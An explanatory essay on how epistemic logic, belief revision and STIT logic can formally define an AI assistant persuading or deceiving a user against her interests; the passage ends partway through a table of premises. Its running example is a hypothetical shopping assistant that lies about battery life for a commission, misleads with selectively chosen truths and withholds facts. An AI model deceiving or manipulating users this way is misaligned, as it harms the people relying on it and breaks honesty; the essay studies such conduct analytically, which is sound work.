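# Can an AI system that knows a user's preferences be formally said to persuade the user against their interests?

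## What is being asked, and which ideas does an answer need?

Persuasion is an act by which one agent knowingly gets another to believe something. An agent is anything that acts on information, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Most persuasion is harmless and much of it is useful, as when a doctor persuades a patient that a vaccine is safe and the patient is better off. But sometimes the persuader knows what the other person wants and gives her a belief that leads her to a choice that is bad for her. Logicians have tried to define when a computer program has done this to its user, using formulas that allow proof.

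Maya is deciding whether to buy a pair of headphones, and she asks an AI shopping assistant about them. She has told it that she wants a battery that lasts all day. The assistant knows from test results that this pair's battery does not last that long, but it earns a commission if she buys. It tells her that the battery lasts a full day, and she believes it and buys the headphones. Most people would agree that the assistant persuaded Maya against her interests. It is much less clear what would have to be true for someone to be able to prove it.

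Some companies will soon profit when their AI assistants help to make a sale. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse, Meta's personal agent, in its first six weeks. Shopping is its most common use, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale. That fee resembles the commission in Maya's case, but it isn't evidence that Muse misdescribes anything. Muse can also make the purchase itself, which leaves the user with less to decide. But most shoppers still use AI to find products and then click "buy" themselves, according to the analyst Andrew Lipsman, cited in Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026). A sale to those shoppers still depends on what they believe, and a chatbot can influence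 that a good deal. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that 61.2% of people picked a sponsored book when a chatbot argued for it, compared with 22.4% when a search page merely placed such books near the top.

### Five conditions

The claim that the assistant, knowing Maya's preferences, persuaded her against her interests contains five smaller claims, and each calls for its own evidence.

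1. The assistant knows Maya's preferences. A billboard that praised the battery might have led her to the same purchase, but the advertiser would have known nothing about her in particular and could not have used her wishes against her.
2. The assistant changes what she believes. It could have made the sale without doing so, for instance by hiding every other pair from her.
3. The changed belief produces the choice. If Maya had already settled on this pair for its colour, she would end up with a false belief and a poor battery, and the belief would not explain the purchase.
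4. The choice is bad for her. If this pair suited her in every way that mattered, the assistant would have misled her without harming her. What "bad for her" means is a hard question, since a person's interests (what is in fact good for her) may differ from what she now prefers.
5. The assistant knows or intends all this. Suppose the manufacturer had supplied a false figure for battery life and the assistant had passed it on in good faith. Maya would be just as badly off, but the charge against the assistant would be carelessness at most.

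Logicians use "influence" to mean getting someone to make a certain choice by any means. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) divides influence into persuasion, which changes people's beliefs, and regimentation, which adds or removes options. In the paper's example, a bot on a medical website persuades a man called John to take an addictive painkiller by changing his beliefs. His wife Ann later stops him by hiding the pills, which removes the option without changing his beliefs.

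Writers on AI disagree about which of the five conditions are part of the meaning of "persuasion". *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users. The definition does not require intent, because a system may change beliefs that its designers never meant it to change. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) notes that some philosophers count threats and force as persuasion, while others reserve the word for reasoned argument. The paper's own usage falls between these and includes both rational persuasion and manipulation.

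Influence alone is not objectionable. Almost any AI system that interacts with people influences them, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out, and sometimes they ask for it. For example, someone might want a recommender system to get them to study more mathematics. Maya's case must therefore be objectionable because of the harm, what the assistant knew, or the method it used.

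### Worlds, knowledge and belief

Four of the five conditions mention knowledge or belief, so a proof needs exact definitions of both. The standard definitions go back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) and rely on the idea of a possible world, which is a scenario that settles at least every fact under discussion. Pacuit (2012) remarks in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that the term is not metaphysical.

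The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives an example in which Zoe can hear the yard but cannot see it. A hen would cluck, but the dog never barks. There may or may not be a hen in the yard, and there may or may not be a dog, so there are four possible worlds. In the actual world, there is a hen and no dog. The clucking lets Zoe rule out the two worlds without a hen, but the two worlds with a hen sound the same to her. So she knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

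Logicians write Kₘφ for "Maya knows that φ", where K stands for knowledge and the subscript names the agent. The formula is true at a world w exactly when φ is true at every world that Maya, in w, cannot rule out. Nobody can rule out the actual world, so whatever an agent knows is true. Computer scientists often apply this definition to machines by treating two worlds as indistinguishable to a processor when its variables have the same values in both. This gives a sense in which a machine knows things, without any claim about its inner life.

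Beliefs can be false, so the model also needs a plausibility order, in which each agent ranks the worlds she cannot rule out from most to least likely. An agent believes a statement φ when it is true in all the worlds she ranks as most likely. For Maya, this is written Bₘφ. Let p stand for "the battery lasts all day" and q for "the headphones are comfortable after an hour". Just after the assistant's message, Maya's situation looks like this, with w1 as the actual world.

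| World | Battery lasts (p) | Comfortable (q) | Maya's ranking | Can the assistant rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | no | yes | less plausible | no |
| w2 | no | no | less plausible | no |
| w3 | yes | yes | most plausible | yes |
| w4 | yes | no | most plausible | yes |

Maya cannot rule out any of the four worlds, so she doesn't know whether p is true. But p is true in both of her top worlds, so she believes it. She has no belief about comfort, because her top worlds differ on it. The assistant has the test results and can rule out w3 and w4. In both remaining worlds, the battery fails and Maya believes that it lasts, so the assistant knows that p is false and that she believes p. In symbols, this is Kₛ(¬p ∧ Bₘp), where s stands for the system, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The structure comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*,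 where an expert knowingly lies to a listener who trusts him, though not absolutely. Dynamic epistemic logic is a family of logics for describing changes such as how a message rearranges a listener's ranking.

The lower ranks matter too. Pacuit describes two people, Ann and Bob, and two coins in separate drawers. Both believe that both coins lie heads up, but Ann thinks the coins are unrelated, while Bob thinks they are somehow linked. If they suppose that the first coin is tails, Ann still believes that the second is heads, and Bob believes that it is tails. They rank the worlds differently even though they started with the same beliefs about how the coins lie. To predict how Maya will take a piece of news, an assistant therefore needs to know both what she currently believes and what she would believe if she had to give up one of those beliefs.

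These models idealise people a good deal. Every agent knows all the logical consequences of what she knows, an assumption that has drawn more criticism than any other in the field. If Maya knows the battery's capacity and how much current the headphones draw, then in the model she also knows how long they will play, even if she has never done the division. The model therefore can't represent a seller who profits from her poor arithmetic. The usual models also fix the list of relevant facts at the start, so they can't represent a customer who has never thought about battery life, or a seller who deliberately avoids mentioning it. Logicians have built richer but more complicated systems that can represent unawareness.

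### Preference

A preference is an agent's own ranking of outcomes. Bonnet and colleagues use about the simplest useful ranking, in which each course of events is good, neutral or bad for the agent. Each agent has one thing she likes and one she dislikes. A course of events is good if she gets what she likes and avoids what she dislikes, bad if she does neither, and neutral otherwise.

Suppose Maya likes having new headphones that play all day and dislikes paying for a pair that does not. Buying is then good if the battery lasts and bad if it fails. Walking away is neutral either way, because she goes without the headphones and keeps her money. In the table, the battery lasts in every world that Maya finds most plausible, so she buys. In the actual world the battery fails, so the purchase is bad. Nobody has changed what she wants, and her reasoning is sound given what she believes. The assistant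 only needed to know her preferences and supply the belief that would make buying look best.

Maya's ranking of outcomes varies from world to world, so the model can already express "the assistant knows Maya's preferences". The statement is true when she ranks outcomes the same way in every world the assistant cannot rule out. The three-step scale is coarse, though, because wasting five dollars and wasting five hundred both count as bad. It also cannot represent a purchase that is slightly worse than the alternative, which is probably the more common result of commercial advice.

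### What a formal definition can and cannot do

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a loose concept with an exact one. He wanted the new concept to be exact, similar enough to the old one, fruitful and, other things being equal, simple. The two concepts could still differ in what they covered. For example, biologists did well to stop counting whales as fish, although the everyday word had included them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that, on his approach, no explication is the correct one, and several can coexist for different purposes.

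His work on confirmation shows the benefit of writing out a definition. When scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, they may mean that it makes the hypothesis likely or only that it makes the hypothesis likelier than before. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Separating the two meanings removes the absurdity, because some of the assumptions are about one meaning and some are about the other. "Persuade" is also ambiguous. The definition that Bonnet and colleagues adopt covers both giving someone a new belief and maintaining a belief she already has. If Maya had arrived convinced that the battery was good and the assistant had only kept her from doubting it, some people would call that persuasion and some would not. A written definition lets them see that they differ on this point.

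Exact definitions also have unintended consequences. For example, the list of conditions includes the phrase "knows or intends". An agent can only know what is true, so if the assistant knows that its message changes Maya's belief, that the new belief causes the purchase and that the purchase is bad for her, then all three are true. Proving that the assistant knows these things therefore proves the things themselves. The same inference fails for "intends", because an intended outcome may not happen. The phrase therefore covers two different charges, which require different evidence.

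Deception is persuading someone of what the persuader believes to be false. An agent knows a statement if it is true in every world the agent cannot rule out, and believes it if it is true in the most plausible of those worlds, so an agent believes everything it knows. Therefore, if an assistant knows the battery fails and persuades Maya that it lasts, it has deceived her. This is a small theorem, and a machine can check each step of its proof.

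Bonnet and colleagues give a longer proof of this sort for John and the painkiller. Two of their nine premises concern Ann and the hidden pills. From the other seven they derive that the bot deceives John malevolently, meaning that it persuades him of something it believes is false, and it believes that being persuaded will be bad for him.

A proof like this leaves open whether the definition fits the word. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing an ordinary concept with an exact one does not solve the original problem and serves only "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so nothing is lost when they disappear. That is a fair reply for some old puzzles of metaphysics, but it is weaker for Maya, whose complaint does not come from vague language. She wants to know whether the assistant wronged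 her in the sense in which people wrong one another, and a clear verdict about something else would be of no use to her. The definition's similarity to the ordinary concept therefore has to count for more here than it did with whales.

The proof also takes its seven premises as given. According to some of them, the bot knows what John regards as a good outcome, that its message will change his beliefs, that he will pick the option that promises him the best result, and that the drug is addictive and addiction is bad for him. These premises cover most of what one would want to find out about a real bot, and the logic cannot be used to check them. Pacuit notes that, in general, a model of this kind records what the modeller takes the agents to know. In the table above, the assistant can rule out w3 and w4 because the story gives it the test results. For an assistant on sale today, someone would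 have to establish what it knows from its logs, design or behaviour.

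## How does a logic describe a message that changes someone's mind?

One premise of the proof about John and the painkiller was that the bot's message would change what he believed. Logicians can instead work out how a particular message would affect a person's beliefs, given a model of what she believes and how she would revise those beliefs.

### Expanding, contracting and revising

The classic theory of belief revision, from 1985, is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. Van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, describe three operations on such a set. Expansion adds a sentence and its consequences. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision adds a sentence that may contradict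 the set while keeping the result consistent, which amounts to removing the sentence's negation and then expanding. Suppose Maya believes that a certain firm made a pair of headphones and that all the firm's headphones last all day. If she then accepts that this pair doesn't last all day, she must give up one of those two beliefs. The AGM postulates, which are rules for rational revision, don't determine which one.

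A plausibility order can determine which belief Maya keeps. She looks at the worlds in which the news is true and believes whatever holds in the most plausible of them. If she is surer of who made the headphones than of how the firm's whole range performs, she keeps the belief about the maker. What she believes given the news is called a conditional belief, written Bₘ(ψ | φ). It means that, among the worlds Maya cannot rule out, ψ is true in the most plausible ones where φ is true.

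### Messages that delete worlds

Dynamic epistemic logic adds messages to the notation. The simplest message is a public announcement, a true statement that everyone hears and accepts without question. Jan Plaza published the first logic of such announcements in 1989, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The formula [!φ]ψ means "after the announcement of φ, ψ is true". At a world where φ is true, the formula is true if and only if ψ is true there after every world where φ is false is deleted. At a world where φ is false, the formula counts as true by default, because nobody could truthfully announce φ there.

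For any ψ about the headphones themselves, this equivalence always holds:

[!φ]Bₘψ ↔ (φ → Bₘ(ψ | φ))

In words, a true announcement of φ will leave Maya believing ψ exactly when she already believes ψ on the condition that φ. Logicians call this a reduction axiom because it replaces a statement about an announcement with one that doesn't mention the announcement. Applying such axioms repeatedly turns any statement about the effects of announcements into a statement about people's knowledge and beliefs beforehand. An assistant that knew Maya's conditional beliefs could therefore predict her reaction without trying the message on her. The calculation also takes little computing time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, in the basic logic of announcements and knowledge, the time needed to check a formula against a given model grows only polynomially.

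The restriction to facts about the headphones matters because a message about Maya's beliefs, such as "This pair won an award and you don't believe it," may be true when the assistant says it but become false as soon as she accepts it. The AGM postulate that requires an agent to believe the new sentence after revising therefore fails for messages about the hearer's own mind. The general axiom handles these messages by replacing ψ on the right with [!φ]ψ, so that Maya's condition concerns what will be true after the announcement.

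### A true message that misleads

Now let r stand for "the headphones won an award" and l for "the battery lasts all day". Maya is considering three worlds.

| World | Won an award (r) | Battery lasts (l) | Maya's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | no | no | most plausible |
| w2 | yes | yes | next |
| w3 (actual) | yes | no | least plausible |

She thinks that the pair probably won nothing and has a poor battery. If it did win an award, she thinks the battery is probably good. In fact it won an award for its sound, and the battery is poor. (The table omits a pair with a good battery and no award. Adding that world at the bottom of her ranking would change none of the results below.)

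At the start Maya believes ¬l, because l is false in w1. Her belief is true, although w1 is not the actual world and she is wrong about the award. She wants the headphones only if the battery lasts, so she doesn't buy them.

The assistant then tells her, truthfully, that the headphones won an award. This deletes w1. The most plausible world left is w2, where the battery lasts, so she now believes l and buys the headphones. The true message has replaced her true belief with a false one, and the purchase is bad for her. The reduction axiom gives the same result before the assistant speaks. Since r is true at w3, and the most plausible world where r is true is w2, [!r]Bₘl is already true.

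If the assistant also says, truthfully, that the battery does not last, this rules out w2 too. Only w3 remains, and Maya knows everything about the headphones that the model covers. She would no longer want them. The assistant has four options, since it can tell her either of the two relevant truths, both, or neither.

| What the assistant announces | Worlds left, most plausible first | Maya's belief about the battery | Does she buy? |
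|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | w1, w2, w3 | it fails (true) | no |
| r | w2, w3 | it lasts (false) | yes |
| ¬l | w1, w3 | it fails (true) | no |
| r and ¬l | w3 | it fails (true) | no |

Only one of the assistant's four options leads to a sale, and that option misleads Maya. Every sentence available to the assistant is true, so the harm comes from which ones it chooses to say. The two announcements leave Maya in the same final state in either order, but if the award comes first, she wants to buy until she hears about the battery. An assistant that took her payment before mentioning the battery would still make the sale, even though it had told her the whole truth by the end.

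Van Benthem and Smets give an example with the same structure, called "Misleading with the truth", and remark that such cases have turned up independently in philosophy, computer science and game theory. A rule against false statements by shopping assistants would therefore not protect Maya. Requiring the assistant to disclose what it knows about the battery would protect her, but someone has to know in advance that the battery is what matters to her.

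### Beliefs that survive any truth

Another customer might start with the same beliefs as Maya but be impossible to mislead in this way. Suppose she ranks w1 first, w3 second and w2 last. She too believes that there was no award and that the battery fails. When she hears about the award, she rules out w1 and w3 moves to the top, so she still believes that the battery fails and leaves without buying.

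The second customer has what logicians call a safe belief, and Maya does not. An agent safely believes φ when φ is true in the actual world and in every world she ranks at least as high. For the second customer, those worlds are w1 and w3, and the battery fails in both. For Maya, they are all three worlds, and in w2 the battery lasts. Logicians have proved that an agent safely believes φ exactly when she believes φ conditional on each true proposition. So if a customer safely believes that the battery is poor, no selection of facts about the headphones will change her mind. If she believes it but not safely, some truth would make her give the belief up, although the assistant may not know that truth.

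Some philosophers define knowledge this way. On the defeasibility account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson (1969) and to later formal work by Robert Stalnaker, to know something is to have a belief that no further truth would overturn. This is weaker than the knowledge operator K, which requires that no information, even false information, would overturn the belief. The second customer does not know in the sense of K that the battery fails, because she has not ruled out w2, and a trusted lie could still change her mind. But she does know it in the defeasibility sense. Maya did not, so on this account the true belief she lost because of the assistant was not knowledge.

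That conclusion seems a little harsh on Maya. The news of the award overturns her belief, but the full facts would restore it, and one might think that a belief supported by the whole truth should still count as knowledge even if part of the truth is misleading. Who is right about the word "knowledge" doesn't matter much here. Either way, safety separates the customers whom an honest but selective seller can mislead about the battery from those it can't.

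Maya cannot tell whether her belief is safe, because safety depends on which world is actual. In w1, the world she finds most plausible, the battery fails and no other world ranks as high, so her belief would be safe there. She therefore believes that it is safe. Likewise, anyone who holds a belief in these models also believes that no truth could overturn it. The assistant knows that w3 is the actual world and, if it also knows Maya's ranking, it knows that she is wrong to think her belief is safe.

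### How much the hearer trusts the source

An announcement that deletes worlds is irrevocable. Once w1 is gone, nothing can make Maya believe again that the headphones won no award. Logicians call this hard information, and few people would treat a shopping assistant's word that way. More often, a listener accepts a message for now but remains willing to drop it. This is soft information, which keeps all the worlds and changes only their order of plausibility.

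A message can reorder the worlds in many ways. In a radical upgrade, every world where the message is true moves above every world where it is false, and each group keeps its old order. In a conservative upgrade, only the most plausible worlds where the message is true move to the top. When Maya hears about the award, a radical upgrade gives her the order w2, w3, w1, and a conservative one gives her w2, w1, w3. Both put w2 first, so either way she believes that the battery lasts, and she buys.

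The two upgrades lead to different beliefs when Maya learns something else. Suppose she later tests the headphones and finds that the battery fails, which removes w2. After the radical upgrade, she moves to w3 and concludes that the pair won an award but has a poor battery. After the conservative upgrade, she moves to w1 and concludes that there was no award either, so she disbelieves the one thing the assistant told her, which was true. An observer who only recorded what Maya believed on the day of the purchase could not tell which upgrade she had made.

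Rodenhäuser (2014), in *A Matter of Trust*, makes the choice of upgrade depend on the source. He borrows an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which someone learns that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle. The source might be a sensational newspaper, a serious one, the Brazilian government, a television documentary, an article in *Nature* or a trip to the jungle. The content is the same each time, but it carries increasing weight. Someone who has read about the tigers in the newspaper would still learn something by seeing them, but someone who has already seen them learns nothing from the newspaper. Rodenhäuser represents trust in a source as a function that takes the listener's current state and a message and gives the state she would move to. The function can vary with the topic, since one may trust a mathematician about mathematics but not about how to organise daily life.

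The assistant then also has to know what Maya trusts it about. If she trusts it about awards but ignores what it says about batteries, telling her about the award will work better than lying about the battery.

### False messages

The announcement operator cannot represent a lie. If the assistant announced that the battery lasts when it doesn't, the rule for announcements would delete the actual world, so the definition excludes this case. Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld proposed that a logic of announcements should describe what happens when people take a message to be true, whether or not it is. In their approach, the actual world stays in the model after a lie, but the listener stops considering it possible.

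This works as long as the listener has no contrary opinion. If she already believes the opposite, the message rules out every world she considers possible, and by the usual definition she then believes everything, including contradictions. *True Lies* (2016) describes one version of the problem, in which a hearer falsely told that she believes something ends up with inconsistent beliefs. Real customers instead change their minds or doubt the speaker when they hear something that contradicts what they thought.

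Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss (2009), in *Epistemic Logic and Information Update*, avoid the difficulty by including the listener's uncertainty about the message. They model a successful lie with two possible events, one in which the speaker knows that the sentence is true and one in which he doesn't. Only the speaker can tell which event is taking place, but the listener finds it more plausible that he is telling the truth. Each new world is a pair of an old world and an event that could happen there. The listener ranks the pairs by how plausible the event is, and uses her old ranking of the worlds to break ties.

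In their example, Bao has secretly learned that a coin lies heads up. He tells Amina that he knows it lies tails up, and she believes him. She learns the truth from a later public announcement that he knows it lies heads up. Maya's case works the same way. Suppose that, instead of mentioning the award, the assistant tells her that it knows the battery lasts. This could be honest only in w2, so w2 paired with honesty goes to the top. W1 and w3, each paired with a lie, go below it. Maya believes that the battery lasts and buys.

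The lie and the true message about the award produce the same false belief and the same purchase, but they differ in what she can find out later. If the assistant lied and she then discovers that the battery fails, both remaining worlds are ones where it lied, so she knows that it did. If she discovers this after the true message, the only remaining world is w3, where everything the assistant told her was correct, though she may still resent the omission. An assistant that needed to keep its customers' trust would therefore have a reason to prefer the true message to the lie.

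A speaker can also assert something without knowing whether it is true, as when an assistant with no test data makes up a figure for battery life. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) calls this bluffing and models it with a separate operation from lying. But in the model of Bao's lie, a lie only requires that the speaker not know the sentence is true, so bluffs count as lies. If Maya's assistant bluffed with no belief about the battery, it would persuade her without deceiving her, because deception requires the persuader to believe that the claim is false.

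*True Lies* studies false announcements that become true because the listener believes them. Suppose a customer has no opinion about a battery that in fact fails, and the assistant tells her, "Either the battery lasts or you already believe that it does." The sentence is false. She knows that she has no such belief, so if she accepts the sentence, she must conclude that the battery lasts. Her new belief makes the sentence true, but the belief itself is false because the battery still fails. A definition of deception should therefore depend on whether that belief is false. If it depended only on whether the assistant's sentence was false after she accepted it, this case would not count as deception.

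### What the hearer has to be like

All these calculations still assume that the listener reasons perfectly. Baltag and colleagues defend this assumption for reasoning about an opponent, since a strategy that works against a perfect reasoner will not fail because the opponent turns out to be clever. For reasoning about oneself or one's allies, they consider it safer to allow for mistakes. Someone checking whether an assistant is safe for Maya is on her side, so by their advice should not assume that she reasons perfectly, because a message that would not harm a perfect reasoner might still mislead her when she is tired.

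The listener also has a fixed rule for changing her mind, which in most of these models gives great weight to the latest message. Van Benthem and Smets point out that a single signal can make an agent believe something she has had evidence against all her life. Real customers are often more stubborn. Rodenhäuser requires that hearing the same message twice from the same source have the same effect as hearing it once. This is reasonable for an ideal listener, but it means his model cannot represent an assistant that wears a customer down by repetition.

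Finally, the modeller has to specify a fixed degree to which the listener trusts the source. Van Benthem and Smets attribute the softness of soft information to the listener's response, not to the signal. The model of lying attributes it to the listener's view of what kind of event is taking place. The second approach is more flexible because one update rule can cover many kinds of listener. With either approach, a model may predict Maya's purchase correctly only because the modeller chose the right degree of trust. Plausibility orders also contain no numbers, so probabilities are needed to represent a message that makes a good battery seem slightly more likely to Maya without changing what she believes.

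### What the announcement leaves out

The formula [!r]Bₘl describes what the news of the award would do to Maya's beliefs, and it contains no term for the assistant. It is equally true if a friend tells her about the award, if she reads about it on the box, or if she never learns of it.

Logicians can partly represent the speaker by treating a message as "the speaker knows that φ" instead of plain φ. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann and Bob each hold a red or white card and see only their own. Ann, whose card is red, says that they do not both have white cards. That sentence alone rules out one of the four possible deals. But Ann could know it only if her own card was red, so Bob can rule out two. A suspicious Maya might reason similarly about why an assistant that has the test results chose to talk about the award. The plain announcement of r does not support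 this reasoning, because it leaves out what the assistant could have said instead.

A speaker who knows its subject may still have any purpose, or none. The philosopher John Searle's conditions for a proper assertion include that the speaker believes the statement, has evidence for it and is not telling the hearer something she obviously already knows. The assistant's remark about the award meets all three. *Beyond the Spell* (Icard and Fervari, 2024) defines misdirection as an intentional action and distinguishes operators who mean to inform from those who mean to mislead. It also distinguishes hiding information, which takes an effective act of concealment, from merely withholding it. The assistant withheld the fact about the battery, and a logical operator for announcements does not apply to silence.

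Announcement operators also leave out Maya's purchase. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished between uttering words, informing people by uttering them, and getting people to do something as a result. When a bartender says that the bar will close in five minutes, he informs his customers of the time and gets them to order a last drink. Announcement operators cover the informing and the change in belief. In the tables above, the step from "she believes the battery lasts" to "she buys" came from an extra assumption about how Maya chooses. To attribute the purchase to the assistant, a logic also needs a way to express that one agent brought about another's choice.

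## When does a logic say that a system has persuaded a user to do something?

To attribute Maya's purchase to the assistant, a logic has to represent what each of them could have done instead. Logicians who study agency do this with the phrase "the agent sees to it that", abbreviated STIT. Bonnet and colleagues combine a STIT logic with possible worlds like those in the earlier examples. They use the result, Epistemic Volitional Action Logic (EVAL), to define persuasion, influence and deception.

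### Seeing to it that something happens

In a STIT logic, several futures are open at each moment. A history is one complete course of events passing through that moment. An agent's choice rules out some histories but usually leaves more than one. Suppose the assistant can either praise the battery or keep quiet, and Maya will then either buy or leave. Four histories are open, and two remain if the assistant praises the battery.

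In the plain sense, an agent sees to it that φ when φ is true in every history that its choice leaves open, whatever anyone else does. Logicians write this as [i:cstit]φ, where i is the agent and the c stands for Brian Chellas, who proposed the operator. The plain sense is too generous, because anything inevitable is true in every history. The assistant would see to it that two and two make four. The deliberative version therefore adds that φ was avoidable:

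[i:dstit]φ = [i:cstit]φ ∧ ¬□φ

Here □φ means that φ is true in every history through the present moment. If Maya will believe that the battery lasts, whether or not the assistant speaks, then the assistant does not deliberatively see to it that she believes this.

*A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* (Lorini and Sartor, 2014) defines influence in terms of rational choices, meaning choices that fit an agent's own preferences. Under this definition, the assistant influences Maya to buy when it sees to it that every rational choice of hers leads to her buying. She can still do otherwise, but only by going against what she prefers. The definition leaves her this option because, as the paper proves, the assistant cannot see to it that Maya sees to it that she buys if her own act is deliberative. If the assistant's choice guaranteed the purchase, no history would remain in which she walked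 away, so buying would not be something she deliberatively did.

In one example, an apple, a banana and a pear are on a table, and two people will eat one each. The second person likes apples best and pears least. If the first person eats the apple, the second can still eat either of the other fruits, but only the banana is a rational choice. The first person has therefore influenced the second to eat the banana without saying anything.

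### What agents know and how they choose

In EVAL, each possible world includes a history, so an agent can be unsure about both the facts and what people will do. Each world is either plausible or implausible to an agent, and she believes whatever is true in all the plausible ones. Each history is good, neutral or bad for her, as before.

An agent that is still deciding does not yet know what it will do, so EVAL has two knowledge operators. Kᵢφ means that i knows φ whichever option it is about to take (ex ante knowledge), and Kᵢᵖᵒˢᵗφ means that i knows φ given the option it has chosen (ex post knowledge). Before choosing, the assistant knows only that Maya will believe in the battery if the assistant praises it, but once it has chosen to do so, it knows that she will.

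To predict what Maya will do, the assistant must also know how she chooses when she is unsure. In EVAL, she can be an optimist or a pessimist. An optimist picks an option whose best plausible outcome is at least as good as that of any other option. A pessimist compares the worst plausible outcomes instead. Suppose Maya finds it plausible both that the battery lasts and that it fails. Buying may then turn out good or bad, while leaving is neutral, so she buys if she is an optimist and leaves if she is a pessimist. Neither type considers how likely each outcome is, so an optimist would buy even if the battery lasted in only one plausible world and failed in many others.

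### The definitions

Persuasion is the following:

Persuades(i, j, φ) = Kᵢᵖᵒˢᵗ [i:dstit] X Bⱼφ

X means "at the next step", and the whole formula means "given what it has chosen to do, i knows that it deliberatively sees to it that j will next believe φ". For the assistant to persuade Maya that the battery lasts, she must come to believe this in every history where it makes the remark. There must also be some history where the assistant does something else and she does not come to believe it, and the assistant must know both of these facts. The belief may be true or false, and Maya does not have to act on it.

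Influence has the same structure, with a choice in place of the belief:

Influences(i, j, φ) = Kᵢᵖᵒˢᵗ [i:dstit] X (Ratⱼ → [j:cstit]φ)

The formula means that i knows that it sees to it that, if j next chooses rationally, she will see to it that φ. Ratⱼ means that j chooses rationally, and the formula has one version for optimists and another for pessimists. Unlike the 2014 definition, EVAL doesn't require the influenced person to keep an alternative, so someone who removes all but one of a person's options still influences her. EVAL does require the influencer to have had an alternative that might have led to a different result, which Lorini and Sartor required only for what they called strong influence.

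Deception and its varieties add clauses about what the persuader believes or knows.

| Act | What it adds | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Deceives(i, j, φ) | Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ BᵢX¬φ | i persuades j of φ and believes that φ will be false |
| Smooth-talking | Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ ¬KᵢᵖᵒˢᵗX¬φ ∧ ¬KᵢᵖᵒˢᵗXφ | i persuades j of φ without knowing whether φ will be true |
| Malevolent deception | Deceives(i, j, φ) ∧ BᵢX(Bⱼφ → badⱼ) | i believes that if j believes φ, things will go badly for j |
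| Benevolent deception | Deceives(i, j, φ) ∧ BᵢX(Bⱼφ → goodⱼ) | i believes that if j believes φ, things will go well for j |
| Reckless deception | Deceives(i, j, φ) ∧ ¬KᵢᵖᵒˢᵗX(Bⱼφ → goodⱼ) ∧ ¬KᵢᵖᵒˢᵗX(Bⱼφ → badⱼ) | i knows neither of these things |

The original assistant, which has the test results and lies about the battery, deceives Maya malevolently. An atheist who persuades people that good behaviour will get them into heaven, hoping they will behave better, deceives them benevolently.

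The categories overlap more than their names suggest, because some clauses in the definitions refer to belief and others to knowledge. If the assistant believes that the purchase will be bad for Maya but does not know it, its deception is both malevolent and reckless. If it knows that the purchase will make no difference to her, its deception is still reckless, since it knows neither that the result will be good nor that it will be bad. Smooth-talking is meant to cover complete uncertainty, but its definition also covers someone who firmly believes a claim without knowing it. Logicians who define "bullshit", the nearest notion in the literature, usually require that the speaker believe neither the statement nor its negation, and that requirement would work better here.

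*The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) collects the conditions that most philosophers place on deception. A victim must end up with a belief, and a deceiver must think the belief false, intend the victim to hold it and supply evidence for it. EVAL keeps the victim, the resulting belief and the deceiver's disbelief, but it replaces intention with knowledge and doesn't require evidence. As a result, silence can be deception. Suppose Maya arrives already convinced that the battery lasts, and the assistant could correct her but says nothing. She goes on believing it, she would have stopped if the assistant had spoken, and the assistant knows this. By the formula, the assistant has persuaded and deceived her. This result is useful when the assistant has test results and earns a commission, but the formula would also apply to a stranger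 in the queue who overheard her and kept quiet.

Researchers who test AI agents use looser definitions. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) calls it persuasion when an agent provides information, arguments or framings that the target uses in its reasoning, and deception when the agent introduces false inputs. These definitions are easier to use in experiments because nobody has to prove that the effect was certain, but under them a true remark that misleads is not deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats persuasion and deception as mutually exclusive. A system persuades if it operates as though its claim were true, and otherwise it deceives. By this test, an assistant would be deceiving Maya if it praised this battery to her but steered the company's own staff towards other pairs whenever they needed a long-lasting battery.

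### From a belief to a choice

According to Proposition 3 of the EVAL paper, i influences j to choose option a if i persuades j that a may turn out well for her and that no other option will, and i knows that j will be able to choose a and will choose as an optimist. This is because an optimist looks for the best plausible outcome, and only a offers a good one.

The proposition is nearly right, but it needs a further condition, that without the persuasion the user might rationally have chosen something else. Suppose Maya has a flight tonight. She wants headphones with a battery that lasts, and she dislikes flying without headphones. She expects the battery in this pair to fail. Buying them would be neutral, because she would avoid what she dislikes without getting what she wants. Leaving without them would be bad, so she is going to buy them. The assistant now persuades her that the battery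 lasts, which makes buying look good, and she buys them. The case satisfies every condition in the proposition, but by the paper's definition the assistant has not influenced her, because she would have bought them anyway. Deliberative STIT doesn't carry over from a cause to its consequences, so the assistant can bring about her avoidable belief without bringing about the purchase, which was unavoidable.

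### John, the bot and Ann

These are the nine premises of the proof about John and the painkiller.

| No. | Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bot knows John believes that, if it recommends the drug, he will be free of pain exactly if he takes it | John's trust |
| 2 | The bot knows John believes that, if it recommends the drug, taking it will not make him addicted | John's trust |
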